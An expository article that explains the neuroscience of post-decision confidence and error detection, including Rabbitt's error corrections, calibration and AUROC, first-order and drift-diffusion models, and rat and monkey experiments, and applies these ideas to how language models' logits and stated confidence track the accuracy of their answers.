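# What the Neuroscience of Post-Decision Confidence Can Tell Us About AI Self-Monitoring

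## Judging a decision after it has been made

Post-decision confidence is a person's or animal's estimate, after making a choice, of how likely that choice is to be right. Psychologists treat it as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and neuroscientists have looked for the brain signals behind it. Since about 2023, computer scientists have applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, found no agreed definition and conflicting results.

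In the standard laboratory example, which takes less than a second, a person presses the key that matches a signal as fast as possible. People sometimes press the wrong key, know it at once, and often press the right one without being told. Rabbitt (1966) timed these errors in one task with four possible responses and two with ten. Errors were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than the equivalent correct responses, and so were the presses that corrected them. People slowed down only on the first correct response after the correction.

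*Modeling Behavioral Measures of Error Detection in Choice Tasks* (Steinhauser, Maier and Hübner, 2008) describes the two methods Rabbitt's group used to tell whether someone had noticed an error. In one, people corrected the error by pressing the correct key. In the other, they signaled it, for instance by pressing a neutral key not assigned to any stimulus. People corrected errors faster and more often than they signaled them. Some corrections came less than 40 milliseconds after the error, and *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) puts the fastest at 10 to 20 milliseconds. That is too little time to feel the wrong key go down and choose another, so the correction must already have been under way.

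People sometimes corrected errors involuntarily, even when the experimenters had told them not to. Signalling an error was voluntary and slower, easier to disrupt with a distracting task, and more likely to decline with age. People also sometimes corrected errors they never noticed making. Correcting an error and knowing that one has made it are therefore at least partly separate, so a quick correction is weak evidence that the person knew about the error.

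Rabbitt's explanation, as Yeung and Summerfield retell it, compares a decision to a committee that acts before all the votes are in. The late votes still arrive, and if the first decision was wrong, they tend to go against it. People were worse at catching their errors when the stimulus was shown very briefly, which fits this explanation because a brief stimulus leaves less evidence to come in after the decision.

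### Confidence in a choice and uncertainty about the world

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, define confidence as the degree of belief that one's choice was correct. In symbols,

z = P(a = d | X, a)

where d is the true state of the world (a pattern on a screen is moving left, say), a is the choice, and X is the internal evidence that the person has to go on. In a two-way choice, a confidence of 0.5 amounts to a coin toss. Anything lower means that the person now thinks the other option more likely, and Fleming and Daw treat both error detection and changes of mind as cases of this. Error detection is the judgement that one's choice is more likely wrong than right, reached without outside feedback. A change of mind goes one step further, to the other option.

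With more than two options the step may not follow. Someone who gives a probability of 0.4 to the chosen answer and 0.2 to each of three others thinks the answer is probably wrong, and still has no reason to switch. (Language models usually choose among far more than two answers, so low confidence in their case need not mean that they have a better answer to hand.)

Confidence in this sense is narrower than uncertainty because it applies to a particular answer. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, illustrates the difference with Shakespeare's birthday. A person might spread their belief about the year over 1540 to 1580. That spread is uncertainty about the world, and it exists whether or not the person commits to an answer. Once the person answers "the 1560s", their confidence is the share of the belief that falls inside that decade. The same spread gives much lower confidence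 in the answer "1564", which covers only one year.

### Calibration, sensitivity and skill

Calibration, one measure of confidence ratings, is the match between stated probability and actual frequency. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 100 and a forecaster says "60 per cent" every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella because they are the same every day.

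The second forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on every day that turns out wet and an 80 per cent chance on every day that turns out dry. The forecasts are far too high on the dry days, but they separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, which is called sensitivity. Confidence can be judged in the same way, with "my answer was right" in place of "it will rain". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the equivalent example of a quiz-taker who gets 60 per cent of the questions right and reports 90 per cent confidence in each right answer and 80 per cent in each wrong one.

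Computer scientists usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The first forecaster scores 0. The second scores 0.38, because the gap is 0.1 on 60 days and 0.8 on the other 40.

The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher moves a threshold along the confidence scale and, at each setting, plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) interpret the area the same way for people and models, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher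 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. The first forecaster therefore scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores 1.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two failings to repair. A listener who learns the second forecaster's habits can take "90" to mean wet and "80" to mean dry, but no relabelling of the first forecaster's numbers will separate wet days from dry ones. Real systems fall somewhere between. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, measured a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind. The calibration is respectable, but the stated confidence is a considerably weaker guide to which answers need checking, because in nearly three out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the higher confidence.

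AUROC has a drawback, which is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if self-monitoring has not improved. So researchers also need a measure of skill at the task itself, and the common one is d′ ("d-prime"). Take a listener who must say whether a faint tone was present. d′ is the distance between the listener's typical internal signal when there is a tone and when there is silence, in units of the noise. Researchers compute it as

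d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A listener who reports 84 per cent of the tones, and who wrongly reports a tone in 16 per cent of the silences, has a d′ of about 2. Another who says "yes" at the least excuse might report 98 per cent of the tones and also half of the silences. If tones and silences are equally common, this second listener is right only 74 per cent of the time against 84, but d′ is again about 2. The two hear equally well and differ in their readiness to say yes.

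*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* applies the same principle to confidence: a measure of metacognitive ability should not change just because someone prefers low ratings. The statistic meta-d′ measures how well confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect decisions. It uses the same units as d′, which measures skill at the task itself, so researchers can compare the two.

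### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revise that list through a stack of layers. At every layer, each position in the text can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The network uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token (always the most probable under "greedy" decoding), adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next.

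Because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, a request for a confidence rating that comes after the answer cannot affect the activations at the answer's positions. If those activations contain information about the answer's quality, the network computed it before the user asked for the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model's activations just after its answer are exactly the same whether it wrote the answer itself or was given it back as part of a prompt. A person who answers by pressing a key has additional evidence for judging the decision, because they can also draw on the movement of their finger.

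Researchers measure such a system's confidence in two main ways. One is log-probability confidence, which comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses the simplest form of the method, with multiple-choice prompts that end just where the letter of the chosen option should come. One run of the network then gives a probability for each letter, and the highest serves as the confidence. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the token probabilities (by adding their logarithms, hence the name), so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The result is the probability of one particular wording, so a model that splits its probability between two ways of phrasing a correct answer will score low on both.

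Verbal confidence is the rating a model outputs when prompted, either as a number or in a phrase such as "almost certain". The timing of the request matters here too. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* prompts the model for its chance of answering correctly without ever requesting the answer, so the rating is a forecast. Kumaran and colleagues request the answer first and then the rating, as in the human experiments.

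Steyvers and Peters compare the first kind of measure, in which an outside observer infers the model's confidence, with research on rats, in which experimenters infer confidence from how long the animal will wait for a reward. Only verbal confidence is reported by the model itself, and they regard it as the true test of metacognition in a language model, though they note that it has usually tracked accuracy less closely than token probabilities have.

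Three techniques let researchers look at the activations directly:

- A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to read some piece of information, such as whether an answer is correct, from the activations.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output shifts.
- Patching copies activations from one run into another, for example to restore what the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and checks whether the original behaviour returns.

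A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test that with steering and patching.

### Four accounts of the wrong key

Neuroscience has three formal models of how a brain gets from a choice to confidence in that choice. In a first-order model, a single signal determines both the choice and the confidence. A person choosing between two keys presses the one the signal favours, and the same signal can hardly then favour the other, so the simplest version of the model cannot explain how the person could know at once that the press was wrong. In a post-decisional model, evidence keeps accumulating after the press, much as in Rabbitt's account, and confidence comes from the later total. In a second-order model, the brain infers whether the press was right by combining a partly separate evaluation signal with knowledge of which key was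 pressed.

Sceptics accept that people correct their errors and rate their confidence, but doubt that either requires self-monitoring. A correction may be just a second, better-informed response to the same stimulus, and this explanation is hard to dismiss because some people correct errors without noticing them. Confidence ratings raise a similar doubt. Fleming, who is not a sceptic about metacognition, reviews evidence that these ratings draw on cues such as how easily an answer came to mind or how long it took, and these cues are sometimes a poor guide to accuracy.

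Which of these accounts is right affects what we should trust when an AI system says it is sure. Its tone is a bad guide. Steyvers and Peters report that language models seldom express doubt, perhaps because developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favour answers that sound confident. Users also judge longer answers to be more confident, even when the model's internal confidence is the same.

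A model's stated confidence of "90 per cent" may be more informative than its tone, depending on where the number comes from. If the model is only putting its token probabilities into words, the number has the same limits as those probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that under greedy decoding the chosen token is by definition the most probable one, which leaves no basis for detecting an error. Among four options, the chosen letter might have a probability of only 0.3, which is a useful warning, but no other letter will ever have a higher one. A separate evaluation of the finished answer could in principle indicate that the answer is wrong. A number based on how familiar the question looks will be least reliable on unfamiliar questions that resemble familiar ones.

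## Confidence read from the decision signal itself

The case for the first-order model begins with economy. A brain with enough evidence to make a choice already has what it needs to estimate the chance that the choice is right, so the model needs no second system for the estimate. In the version that Fleming and Daw set out, dots on a screen move right (d = +1) or left (d = −1), and the observer gets one noisy reading of the motion, x, from a normal distribution centred on the true direction:

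x ~ N(d, σ²)

Here σ is the size of the noise. The observer answers "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative. The likelihood of x is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) if the dots are moving right and to exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) if they are moving left. When both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule divides the likelihood for the chosen direction by the sum of the two, which simplifies to

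confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²))

Suppose x is 0.8 and σ is 1. The observer answers "right" with a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−1.6)), or about 0.83. A reading of 2 would give 0.98, and a reading of 0.05 would give 0.52. An observer who knows the size of the noise is perfectly calibrated, because answers based on a reading of 0.8 are correct 83 per cent of the time.

Since |x| is never negative, the exponential is never more than 1 and confidence is never less than 0.5. If the dots move right but noise pushes x to −0.3, the observer answers "left" with a confidence of 0.65. The model therefore can't account for the errors that Rabbitt's participants noticed at once.

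### The folded X

The model also predicts that as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence will rise on correct trials and fall on errors. The table shows this for σ = 1, using the average reading as the measure of stimulus strength.

| Strength (average x) | Share of errors | Average \|x\| when correct | Average \|x\| when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
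| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error occurs only when noise outweighs the stimulus. Noise rarely outweighs a strong stimulus, and when it does, the margin is usually small, so the few errors come with weak readings. On a graph of confidence against stimulus strength, the lines for correct and wrong answers start together and spread apart like half of an X, which researchers call the folded-X pattern. They call the probability that a choice is correct, given the decision signal, statistical decision confidence. If stimulus strength varies from trial to trial, the observer has to average over the possible strengths, which changes the formula for confidence, but confidence still rises with |x|.

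### Rats that wait and monkeys that bet

Rats can't rate their confidence, so researchers can infer it from how long they wait for a reward. In experiments published in 2008, Kepecs and colleagues had rats sort odour mixtures into two categories, and made the task harder by moving the mixture closer to the boundary between them. When the reward was delayed, the rats waited longer on trials where the model predicted higher confidence. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) notes that the rats were more likely to abandon a trial after a wrong choice. *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, 2010) adds that on those wrong trials they gave up more often when the discrimination was easier, which matches the falling arm of the folded X.

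Kepecs and colleagues also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Many single neurons there fired at rates that closely matched the model's confidence. Learning which odours tend to be rewarded could not readily explain the match, because a rat going only by the odour would expect the same reward from a given mixture whether it had chosen correctly or not. In *Behavior- and modality-general representation of confidence*, Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) found neurons in this region that tracked statistical decision confidence whether the rat was judging a smell or a sound.

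*Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence* (Costa, 2014) reports that inactivating the region disrupted rats' waiting without making their choices less accurate, so the choice probably happens elsewhere. A first-order theorist would rather find confidence in the neurons that make the decision. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) looked for it in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of two rhesus monkeys, where neurons fire more as evidence accumulates for an eye movement to a particular spot.

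The monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, looked at one of two targets to indicate the direction. A correct answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone. Choosing it guaranteed a reward worth about 80 per cent of the drink for a correct answer. The monkeys couldn't know in advance whether this sure bet would appear, so they had to judge the direction every time. To get the most reward on average, ignoring the time-out, the observer in the worked example would take the sure bet whenever |x| was below about 0.69, so it would narrowly decline it with a reading of 0.8.

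Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined the bet, they were more accurate than on trials of the same difficulty where it wasn't offered. They must therefore have been taking the bet on the particular trials where they were likely to be wrong, rather than only judging how difficult the display was. The pattern held even when Kiani and Shadlen replayed exactly the same dots, so part of the variation came from inside the monkey.

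In 70 LIP neurons, firing rose before the monkey chose the target that the neuron represented and fell before it chose the opposite one. When the monkey was going to take the sure bet, firing stayed at an intermediate level, even before the sure-bet target appeared. Kiani and Shadlen ruled out that this level was an average of high-firing and low-firing trials, because firing varied too little from trial to trial. After they subtracted the average response to each stimulus, the remaining random fluctuations in a neuron's firing still helped to predict the bet. They also fitted a three-parameter model to the monkeys' bets and to their accuracy on trials without a sure bet. The model's predictions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the sure bet, and that accuracy had not been used in the fit. They concluded that this mechanism "removes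 the need to resort to metacognitive explanations", at least in their task.

Recordings alone can't establish that these neurons cause the bets. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* used the same kind of bet, but also used light to suppress neurons in an area that supplies evidence about motion. The suppression biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence, though only for a time. This result fits a single signal for both choice and confidence, but it also fits two partly separate signals that draw on the same motion area.

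*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial network that learned a visual discrimination task by trial and error, with the option of taking a smaller guaranteed reward. It came to represent its choice and its confidence on the same decision variable, much as the LIP neurons seem to.

### Time as evidence

The simple formula leaves out time. In many models of LIP, a decision ends when the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed level. If the signal is always at the same level when the decision ends, that level can't distinguish a confident choice from an unsure one.

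Kiani and Shadlen's solution was to combine the signal with the time taken, because slow decisions tend to come from weak evidence. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) had four people watch moving dots for as long as they liked, then move a handle to one of four targets to report the direction and high or low confidence in a single movement. They modelled the decision as a race between two accumulators of evidence, one for each direction. The winner always ends at the same threshold, so the gap between the two depends on how much evidence the loser has accumulated. A model that based confidence on both this gap and the decision time fitted the results far better than a model that used only one of them.

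More recent recordings also suggest that confidence depends on more than the height of the signal. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded many LIP neurons at once while monkeys answered in their own time. Shortly before the answer, the neurons representing one of the two targets carried information about whether the choice was correct. This information could produce the behavioural signs of confidence seen in people.

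Three of van den Berg and colleagues' four participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, which is the opposite of the folded X. The race model accounts for this too, because strong motion speeds up all decisions, including wrong ones, and quick decisions raise confidence. With a single stream of evidence, confidence in errors can rise or fall as motion gets stronger, depending on how much decision time affects confidence, so a missing folded X doesn't rule out a first-order explanation.

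### Answer logits as a decision signal

A language model's closest equivalent to x is easy to measure. Before a network computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. When only two answers are possible, A and B, the difference between their logits (LD) determines which one has the higher probability:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

This is the curve from the first-order model, with LD in place of 2x/σ². But the shared formula doesn't make LD a measure of evidence. The network might compute its logits partly from things irrelevant to the answer, and the logits could still predict accuracy reasonably well.

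In July 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether LD behaves like a noisy decision signal. (This is separate from the study of Gemma's stated confidence.) They used models that accept images, and borrowed their tasks from animal research. The model had to say which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. The first-order account makes four predictions:

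- **Choice:** the more the stimulus favours an answer, the more often the model gives it.
- **Graded evidence:** LD moves steadily from negative to positive as the stimulus shifts from favouring one answer to favouring the other.
- **Accuracy at equal difficulty:** among stimuli of the same strength, answers with a larger |LD| are more often correct.
- **Folded X:** as the stimulus gets stronger, |LD| rises on correct answers and falls on wrong ones.

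Many cruder scores would satisfy the predictions about choice and graded evidence. The other two are harder to meet, and they require |LD| to vary while the strength of the stimulus stays the same. In a brain, noise takes care of that. A transformer run in the ordinary way has no such noise, so the same image gives the same logits every time. (Random sampling may change which token the software picks, but not the logits.)

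Kumaran and colleagues therefore varied the images instead. They generated many pairs of noise patches for each difference in contrast, shifted the circles by up to six pixels, and changed the position and size of the angular and round shapes. These changes should not affect the correct answer, but they did affect LD, and the spread in LD across many images took the place of internal noise.

The substitution works statistically, but the two kinds of variation are different. A monkey shown the same dots twice may answer differently, whereas a transformer that gets an image wrong will get it wrong with the same logits every time. For the transformer, a confidence of 0.83 can only mean that 83 per cent of answers are correct across all the images that produce the same LD. Rerunning an image adds no information, though moving its circles a few pixels might.

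Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, met all four predictions on all three tasks. On the contrast task, stimulus strength predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.864, |LD| with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. |LD| rose with stimulus strength on correct answers (a slope of 8.08) and fell on wrong ones (−1.11). On the size task, the slopes were 7.21 and −3.70. Qwen also had a strong bias on this task. If the circles had been equal in size, it would have called the lower one larger only about one time in eight.

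The pattern largely held in two Gemma models and in Google's Gemini Flash 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues cut off Gemini's reasoning 90 per cent of the way through and measured LD there, because the logits become extreme once the answer is in the text. For Gemma 3's errors on the contrast task, the line was flat instead of falling. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on the size task, where it was correct only 50.9 per cent of the time.

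To test accuracy at equal difficulty, they sorted the stimuli into four broad bands of strength, but some differences in difficulty remained within each band. These differences probably matter little, because the effect of |LD| barely changed when they added exact stimulus strength to the analysis for Gemma 3 in a later task.

That later task tested memory by asking the models which of two cities had more people, with the ratio of the populations standing in for stimulus strength. Qwen got only 61.8 per cent of 50,000 pairs right, but |LD| still produced a folded X, with slopes of 0.30 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong ones. Gemma 3's folded X was sharper. In both models, however, the AUROC of |LD| was about 0.59, not much better than chance. LD can behave like a decision signal and still be a poor guide to which answers to trust, because the evidence behind it is poor.

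### Withholding an answer

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Qwen's behaviour follows the same signal. After the contrast task, they showed Qwen the image again along with its own answer, and told it to withhold the answer if the chance of being correct was below 60 per cent. Qwen withheld 87.7 per cent of its answers. The remaining answers were correct 99.95 per cent of the time, compared with 92.2 per cent for all answers before it could abstain.

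|LD| predicted which answers Qwen would withhold better than the strength of the stimulus did, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.796. Qwen's decisions also agreed on 91.6 per cent of trials with a simple rule that withholds the answers with the lowest |LD|. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If the rule withheld the same share of answers as Qwen, they would agree on about 78 per cent of trials by chance.

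The researchers' description of Qwen's choices as near-optimal is fair for how it ranked its answers, but Qwen followed the instruction badly. Of the answers it withheld, 91.2 per cent were correct. Only 7.8 per cent of all its answers were wrong, so at most about a fifth of all its answers could belong to a group with less than a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Qwen withheld more than four times that share.

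Kumaran and colleagues had picked the 60 per cent figure by trial and error, because more permissive prompts led Qwen to keep nearly everything and stricter ones led it to withhold nearly everything. The number in the prompt evidently didn't work as a probability threshold. Anyone who wants a model to abstain at a particular level of risk would do better to set the cutoff on |LD| directly, using examples with known answers.

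### A harder visual task

The folded X disappeared when the questions required more reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR benchmark and asked whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a certain kind of object was present. They blurred the images to make the task harder. |LD| still helped predict which answers were correct, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over blur alone. It also rose on correct answers as the images got sharper. But on wrong answers, instead of falling, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four tests and rose in the fourth, when Qwen compared numbers of objects.

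Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as evidence against the first-order account. Extra contrast on the right favours the answer "right", whereas blur only removes information. Researchers can't work out what pattern a model's confidence should follow without knowing what it uses as evidence. The same difficulty could arise in a memory test that asks which of two items appeared more often during an experiment. If a model can't separate this from how common the items are in the world, its confidence would seem irrational even if it made sense given the mixed evidence.

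This defence is reasonable, but it means the test can't count against the account on complex tasks, because a folded X would support the account and its absence would leave the matter open. The first-order reading of logits has good support where experimenters can say in advance what the evidence is, which they can't do for most questions that people put to a language model.

### What the folded X can't settle

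Fleming and Daw simulated all three classes of model and found the folded X in each, so even a clear folded X doesn't show that confidence comes from a first-order process. In the post-decisional and second-order models, the pattern appears because later or separate evidence often contradicts the choice after an error, and contradicts it more strongly when the stimulus is strong. If a rat soon gives up waiting after an error on an easy odour, it may have had only weak evidence for its choice, or it may have picked up good evidence against it, and we can't tell which from the waiting time.

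The models do differ internally. In a first-order model, confidence depends on |x|, the size of the internal signal, in the same way whether the answer is correct or wrong. In the other two, the same |x| can go with high confidence on a correct trial and low confidence on an error. Testing this requires access to the signal that produces the confidence, which is hard to get in a rat and much easier in a language model.

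However, Kumaran and colleagues measured only the answer's logits, so they could not have detected any separate evaluation signal. They accept that one may exist and cite evidence that verbal confidence is partly distinct from the logits. Qwen's abstentions also leave the question open, because the decision to abstain was made on a second run, with Qwen's answer in the input. Qwen may have computed a new signal on that run that happened to agree with LD.

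The decision signal could represent either a probability or only the raw strength of the evidence. These differ because the probability also depends on how noisy the evidence is. With σ = 1, a reading of 0.8 gave a confidence of 0.83, but with σ = 2 the same reading gives only 0.60. An observer who used |x| as confidence would be equally sure in both cases, but wrong more often in the noisier one.

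As long as the noise stays the same, a larger |x| means a higher probability, so both kinds of observer rank their answers in the same order and meet all four predictions. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength and check whether a given |LD| still goes with the same accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues varied only one quantity in each task, so, as they acknowledge, their results can't distinguish the two kinds of observer.

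Psychologists have the same dispute about people. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) compares the two explanations by testing how well each accounts for people's confidence ratings in a visual task. A similar comparison for language models would help developers, who often correct a model's confidence by dividing its logits by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a set of test questions. If the logits reflect only raw evidence, a constant chosen on sharp images will leave the model overconfident on grainy ones.

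## Confidence from evidence that arrives after the choice

The first-order observer takes one reading of the dots and answers. In a post-decisional model, evidence arrives over time, and some of it comes too late to affect the choice. Most such models build on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-way decisions. The model keeps a running total of the evidence, v, which is positive when it favours "right" and negative when it favours "left". The total starts at zero and changes a little at every moment:

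change in v = δ × dt + noise

Here dt is a very short time, and the drift δ is the average rate at which the stimulus pushes the total towards the correct side. Strong motion gives a large drift. The person chooses when the total reaches one of two bounds, +θ for "right" or −θ for "left".

Suppose the drift is 1 per second, the noise adds a variance of 1 per second, and the bounds are at +1 and −1. The observer will be right 88 per cent of the time and take 0.76 seconds on average. If the drift is halved, accuracy falls to 73 per cent and the average time rises to 0.92 seconds. If the drift stays at 1 and the bounds move out to ±1.5, accuracy rises to 95 per cent, but decisions take 1.36 seconds on average. So the same few quantities explain why hard decisions are slow and how people can become more accurate by taking longer.

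Since the total evidence is the same size at every choice, Kiani and Shadlen based confidence partly on decision time. Post-decisional models instead let the total keep changing after the choice. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* points out that without this later change, confidence in this kind of model would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

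### A second reading

The effect is easiest to see with two separate readings, each with σ = 1. The first is +0.3, so the observer answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. The second reading, −0.9, arrives after the answer and brings the total to −0.6. Confidence still refers to the answer already given, so the total keeps its sign:

confidence in "right" = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (−0.6))) ≈ 0.23

The observer now thinks the answer is probably wrong, which makes this a detected error. A second reading of −0.2 would have left the total at +0.1 and confidence at 0.55, so the observer would have doubted the answer without detecting an error.

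If the dots always have a strength of 1, the first reading gives the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time. After the second reading, the observer's confidence falls below 0.5 for about two-thirds of those errors and about 3 per cent of the correct answers. Switching answers in all these cases would cut the error rate to 8 per cent.

### The two-stage model

In 2010, Pleskac and Busemeyer turned this idea into a full model of choice, response time and confidence. In the first stage, evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, which determines the choice. In the second, it accumulates for a further period, τ, and the person picks a confidence rating by comparing the new total with a set of cutoffs.

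On average, the total moves further towards a correct choice during τ and away from a wrong one. With a drift of 1, confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 at the moment of choice, 0.67 a tenth of a second later and 0.84 after half a second. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021) report in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* that people's confidence ratings also become more accurate when more time passes between the choice and the rating.

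The model also explains why people tend to be more confident in quick answers. Strong evidence reaches the bound sooner and then adds more to the total during τ. But people become less confident when an experimenter tells them to hurry. In the model, they set the bounds closer to zero, so the total is closer to zero when the second stage begins.

Yeung and Summerfield describe two research traditions whose findings had seemed to disagree. In studies of confidence, the stimuli are hard to make out, and people are rarely certain they made a mistake. Studies of error monitoring use easy but rushed tasks, and people usually know when they have made a mistake. Two made-up cases show how a single model can produce both results. In each, evidence keeps accumulating for 0.4 seconds after the choice.

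| Task | Drift | Bounds | Average decision time | Errors | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy but rushed | 3 | ±0.5 | 0.15 s | 5% | 87% |
| Hard and unhurried | 0.5 | ±1 | 0.92 s | 27% | 10% |

In the easy task, the evidence that arrives after an error is strong and only has to overcome a small lead for the wrong choice. In the hard task, the late evidence is nearly as weak as the evidence that led to the error.

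In the model, good confidence ratings depend on the late evidence, so experimenters can test the model by changing that evidence. *Post choice information integration* (2015) did this in three experiments by varying what people could still see after they had chosen. This changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* (Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch, 2024) describes a common finding that is hard for the two-stage model to explain. In many tasks, confidence in errors rises with the strength of the stimulus, as it did for most of van den Berg and colleagues' participants, but the model can produce only the folded X. The model also implies that if people waited long enough, their confidence would always drift to one end of the scale.

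To fix this, Hellmann and colleagues divide the final total by a power of the time it took to accumulate, so the same total yields lower confidence if it took longer to reach. A second fix adds a parallel estimate of how clearly the person saw the stimulus. Either change lets the model produce rising confidence in errors. The first also makes the two-stage model more like the competing first-order model, which already used decision time.

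### Hands that change course

If the stimulus disappears when the person responds, any late evidence must already be inside the nervous system. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, looked for this evidence in reaching movements. Three people watched moving dots for up to two seconds and reported the direction by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On most trials the hand went almost straight to a target, but on some it started towards one and veered to the other.

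Most of these changes corrected an error, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start, although they had seen nothing new in between. Resulaj and colleagues estimated that signals take a total of 300 to 400 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the circuits that make the decision, and from there to the arm. So roughly the last third of a second of the motion they watched had reached the eye too late to affect the first choice.

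The researchers could check this because the motion in a random-dot display leans, by chance, slightly more to one side at some moments than at others. Chance fluctuations early in the display predicted the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little effect on it. On trials where the hand later changed course, the late motion tended to favour the target the hand finally reached. This makes it unlikely that people were merely reconsidering old evidence or correcting a slip of the hand.

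In the model that fitted best, the hand changed course only if the total evidence crossed a second bound, on the far side of zero, before a deadline. A simpler rule, in which people wait for all the late evidence and then go with whichever side is ahead, predicts too many changes and puts them all late in the movement. Resulaj and colleagues suggest that people demand the extra evidence because redirecting an arm takes effort. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* repeated the basic experiment with four people and again found that the changes tended to improve accuracy.

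Such delays can also explain Rabbitt's fastest corrections. In monkeys, about 80 milliseconds pass between the end of a decision and the start of the movement. If the total crosses back during that time, the brain can start preparing the correct keypress before the finger finishes pressing the wrong key.

Late evidence can't account for every reversal. Resulaj and colleagues exclude cases where someone mixes up which response goes with which stimulus, or remembers something relevant. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* that people judging motion changed their minds even when no new evidence followed their first decision, mostly when the first response had been slow. The researchers take this as a sign of a separate mechanism.

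### Changes of confidence

In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, each of four targets stood for a direction and a level of confidence, so participants could also veer from "sure" to "unsure" as they reached. They changed course on 2.0 to 8.8 per cent of trials, and all four participants changed their confidence more often than their choice of direction. The late motion tended to support their choice when they became more confident and to favour the other direction when they became less confident. It favoured the other direction more strongly when they switched direction.

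The researchers first fitted their race model to the initial choices, then let both accumulators run for another 235 to 395 milliseconds, depending on the participant. With only four more parameters, the extended model reproduced the main features of the changes in direction and confidence, though it overestimated confidence when the motion was weakest. Like Resulaj's participants, these participants switched only when the evidence favored the other choice by some margin. Effort may explain this too, though *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* links such resistance to the way confidence alters the processing of later evidence.

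Van den Berg and colleagues then imitated an ordinary experiment, in which people choose first and rate their confidence afterwards, by pairing the initial choice with the confidence level that the hand finally reached. The final ratings separated right choices from wrong ones better than the initial ratings did in all but one of 19 comparisons. A continuation of the same process was enough to produce this gap, although someone who saw only the first choice and the final rating might conclude that a separate, better-informed system had judged the choice.

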